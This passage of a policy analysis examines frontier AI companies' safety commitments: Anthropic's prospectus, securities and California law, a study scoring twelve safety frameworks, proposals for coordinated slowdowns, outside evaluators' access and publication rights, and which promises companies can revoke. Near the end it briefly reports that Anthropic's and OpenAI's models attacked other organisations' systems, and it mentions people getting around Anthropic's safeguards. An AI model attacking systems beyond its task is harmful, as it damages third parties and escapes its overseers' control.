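Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Comparing the prospectus with its chief executive's statements supports this view. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, whereas in the prospectus Anthropic attributes the worry to unnamed people who have "raised" it. Chakravorti objects instead that Anthropic considers only how each harm might hurt the company, and he wants a second document about the harm to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but he finds that it describes its efforts more than their results.

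Anthropic's message to investors matches its revised policy on slowing down. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks that in the filing, Anthropic puts AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. If he is right, investors are funding work toward the capability that would trigger Anthropic's strictest remaining promises.

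### What the law enforces

US securities law lets a buyer who loses money sue over a registration statement that was materially false or misleading, without proving that the company intended to deceive. For most later statements, the buyer has to prove intent or recklessness. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.

These rules concern whether a statement was misleading when the company made it. A company misleads investors if it says it will pause when a model crosses a threshold, but its directors have already decided to ignore that threshold. If the directors mean what they say and later change their minds, they have broken a promise but probably not the rules, as long as they stop telling investors that the old policy applies. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto did not bind the company.

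To sue, an investor must also have lost money. If a company broke a safety promise and earned more as a result, its stockholders would have no loss to sue over. A person harmed by the company's model could not sue under these rules either.

The threat of a lawsuit influences how companies word their statements about safety. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a case to proceed against Alphabet for allegedly presenting security flaws as a hypothetical risk when it already knew of one. Anthropic told investors that people "have been" able to get around its safeguards and might do so in future. The same threat discourages firm commitments, because nobody can sue a company over a promise it never made. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic listed its own public warnings about AI as a risk because they "may be used against us in litigation".

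California goes a little further with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Companies can still revise their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI also now meet legal requirements through documents separate from their more ambitious voluntary policies, so a breach of a voluntary policy may carry no fine.

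### Twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the people who do this work. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

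Governance had the largest gap between best practice (75%) and the median company (20%). The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, often without saying clearly who would make the final decision.

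Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and their benchmark comes from an earlier paper by their own organisation, SaferAI. But the governance criteria are fairly simple, and if outsiders cannot tell from a policy who may stop a release, the rest of it is of little use to them. Anthropic scored 34% on the old version of its policy, which it replaced two months later.

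### Calls to slow down together

Once Anthropic had made its strongest promises depend on its rivals, it needed some way to bind those rivals. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require leading companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also let the government block risky training, but Amodei opposed a general pause.

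Anthropic has enough cash to easily afford a 90-day wait, but it fears waiting while its competitors don't. A law would remove that fear, but it might also burden smaller competitors more than the companies that asked for it. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The accusation could be partly true even of executives who are sincerely frightened.

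Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Under US antitrust law, a company can decide on its own to slow down, and rivals can generally campaign together for legislation, but they can't privately agree to hold back their products. The plaintiffs will need to show an agreement, which is harder than showing that several executives said similar things. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that a coordinated pause would require.

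Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The companies are meanwhile building voluntary arrangements. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three plan to open, by early 2027, a standards body without government oversight. Conditional promises require each company to verify what the others do, and such a body could help with that. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House supports self-regulation in general but insists that companies report security incidents, a process it called "not optional".

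### What outside evaluators may publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements a month later with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

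The power to redact matters most for questions about resources. The number of chips a safety team receives is commercially sensitive, so a company could reasonably keep it confidential, which would hide whether the company had kept a promise like the 20% commitment. A delay can also make a finding useless if the model reaches customers first.

Anthropic's scaling policy sets separate terms for people who review its Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in the company, the trust must approve them, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The policy requires a review only if the trust asks for one or if Anthropic has removed important information from a report that covers a highly capable model.

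Evaluators can also become dependent on the companies they assess. An evaluator that will need access to a company's models next year has a reason to soften its criticism this year. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work with AI companies, which reduces the problem but leaves few experienced candidates.

### Which promises a company can break

| Promise | Who can revoke it | What triggers it | What keeping it costs | Who can check |
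|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research budget, such as OpenAI's 20% of computing | Managers, by refusing requests | Nothing; the company owes it from the start | Chips that products and training could use | Staff who see the allocations |
| Release thresholds | OpenAI's leadership; Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | A test result | Weeks of delay and better safeguards | Staff, and evaluators with access |
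| A pause whatever rivals do | Anthropic's board, which did so in 2026 | Inadequate safeguards | Possibly a permanent loss of customers | Outsiders can see a pause but not whether one was due |
| A pause that depends on rivals | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | A clear lead, or safer rivals | Delay with less risk of losing ground | Almost nobody, because it requires rivals' secrets |
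| Employee-like access for evaluators | The company, within its contract | Nothing; access is continuous | Staff time, and embarrassing findings | The evaluators |

A company can revoke most of these promises by itself. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is harder to escape because it ends only if both sides consent. But it commits OpenAI only to keeping a committee with the power to halt a release, without promising that any release will be halted.

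The costs help to explain which promises survive. Suppose a company's safeguards are not ready, and a three-month pause would cost it $4 billion in delayed sales, plus customers worth $30 billion if rivals carry on. A promise to pause regardless would cost $34 billion if they do carry on. If the company promises to pause only when its rivals do too, and there is a 10% chance of that, the expected cost is $0.4 billion, but the promise would stop the dangerous model only one time in ten.

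Dependence on outside funding makes the larger sum harder to accept. A lasting loss of customers is more serious for a company that has committed future revenue to data centres, and some of its investors can defer payments if sales fall short. Investors may not all view such a loss the same way. Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in Anthropic and also profit from its competitors, so they would recover part of what Anthropic lost by pausing, but its founders and employees would not.

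Even so, a company can make a conditional promise without having outside investors. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later. DeepMind's owner could have paid for a long delay, so competition alone seems enough to produce such wording.

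### Whether the early promises were premature

Another explanation, which fits some of the changes well, is that the companies promised too much before anyone understood the problem. In 2023 Anthropic could not have known which tests would work, and it had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined. Its biological tests gave ambiguous results, and a fixed safety margin made little sense without a reliable way to measure it.

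The scoring study offers a rough test of whether missing science is the main obstacle to stronger promises. If it were, even the best companies should write weak promises only where the science is weak. Stelling and colleagues did find weak promises on analysing risks, where the ceiling was only 39%. But appointing a risk officer, arranging an audit or stating who can stop a release requires no scientific breakthrough, and most companies had not done these things, although a few had.

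Anthropic explained dropping its commitment to pause mainly by pointing to what rivals would do. Uncertainty about whether safeguards were adequate does not explain the decision, because a rule against proceeding without adequate safeguards is most useful under that uncertainty, and Anthropic had itself applied stronger safeguards in doubtful cases. The uncertainty did make a pause more likely, and the commitment therefore more burdensome. Money alone is also a poor explanation, since in the same month Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and put several billion dollars of revenue at risk.

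Both companies paused some training in 2026, although their written commitments were weaker than in 2023. By then, both had seen their models attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic had also added a sentence in April to clarify that it might pause even where its policy did not require it to.

Future revisions could help show why companies weakened their promises. If the early promises were premature, companies will probably make firmer ones as their tests improve, whatever their rivals do. If competition was the reason, better tests will make little difference until a law or a verifiable agreement also covers their rivals.
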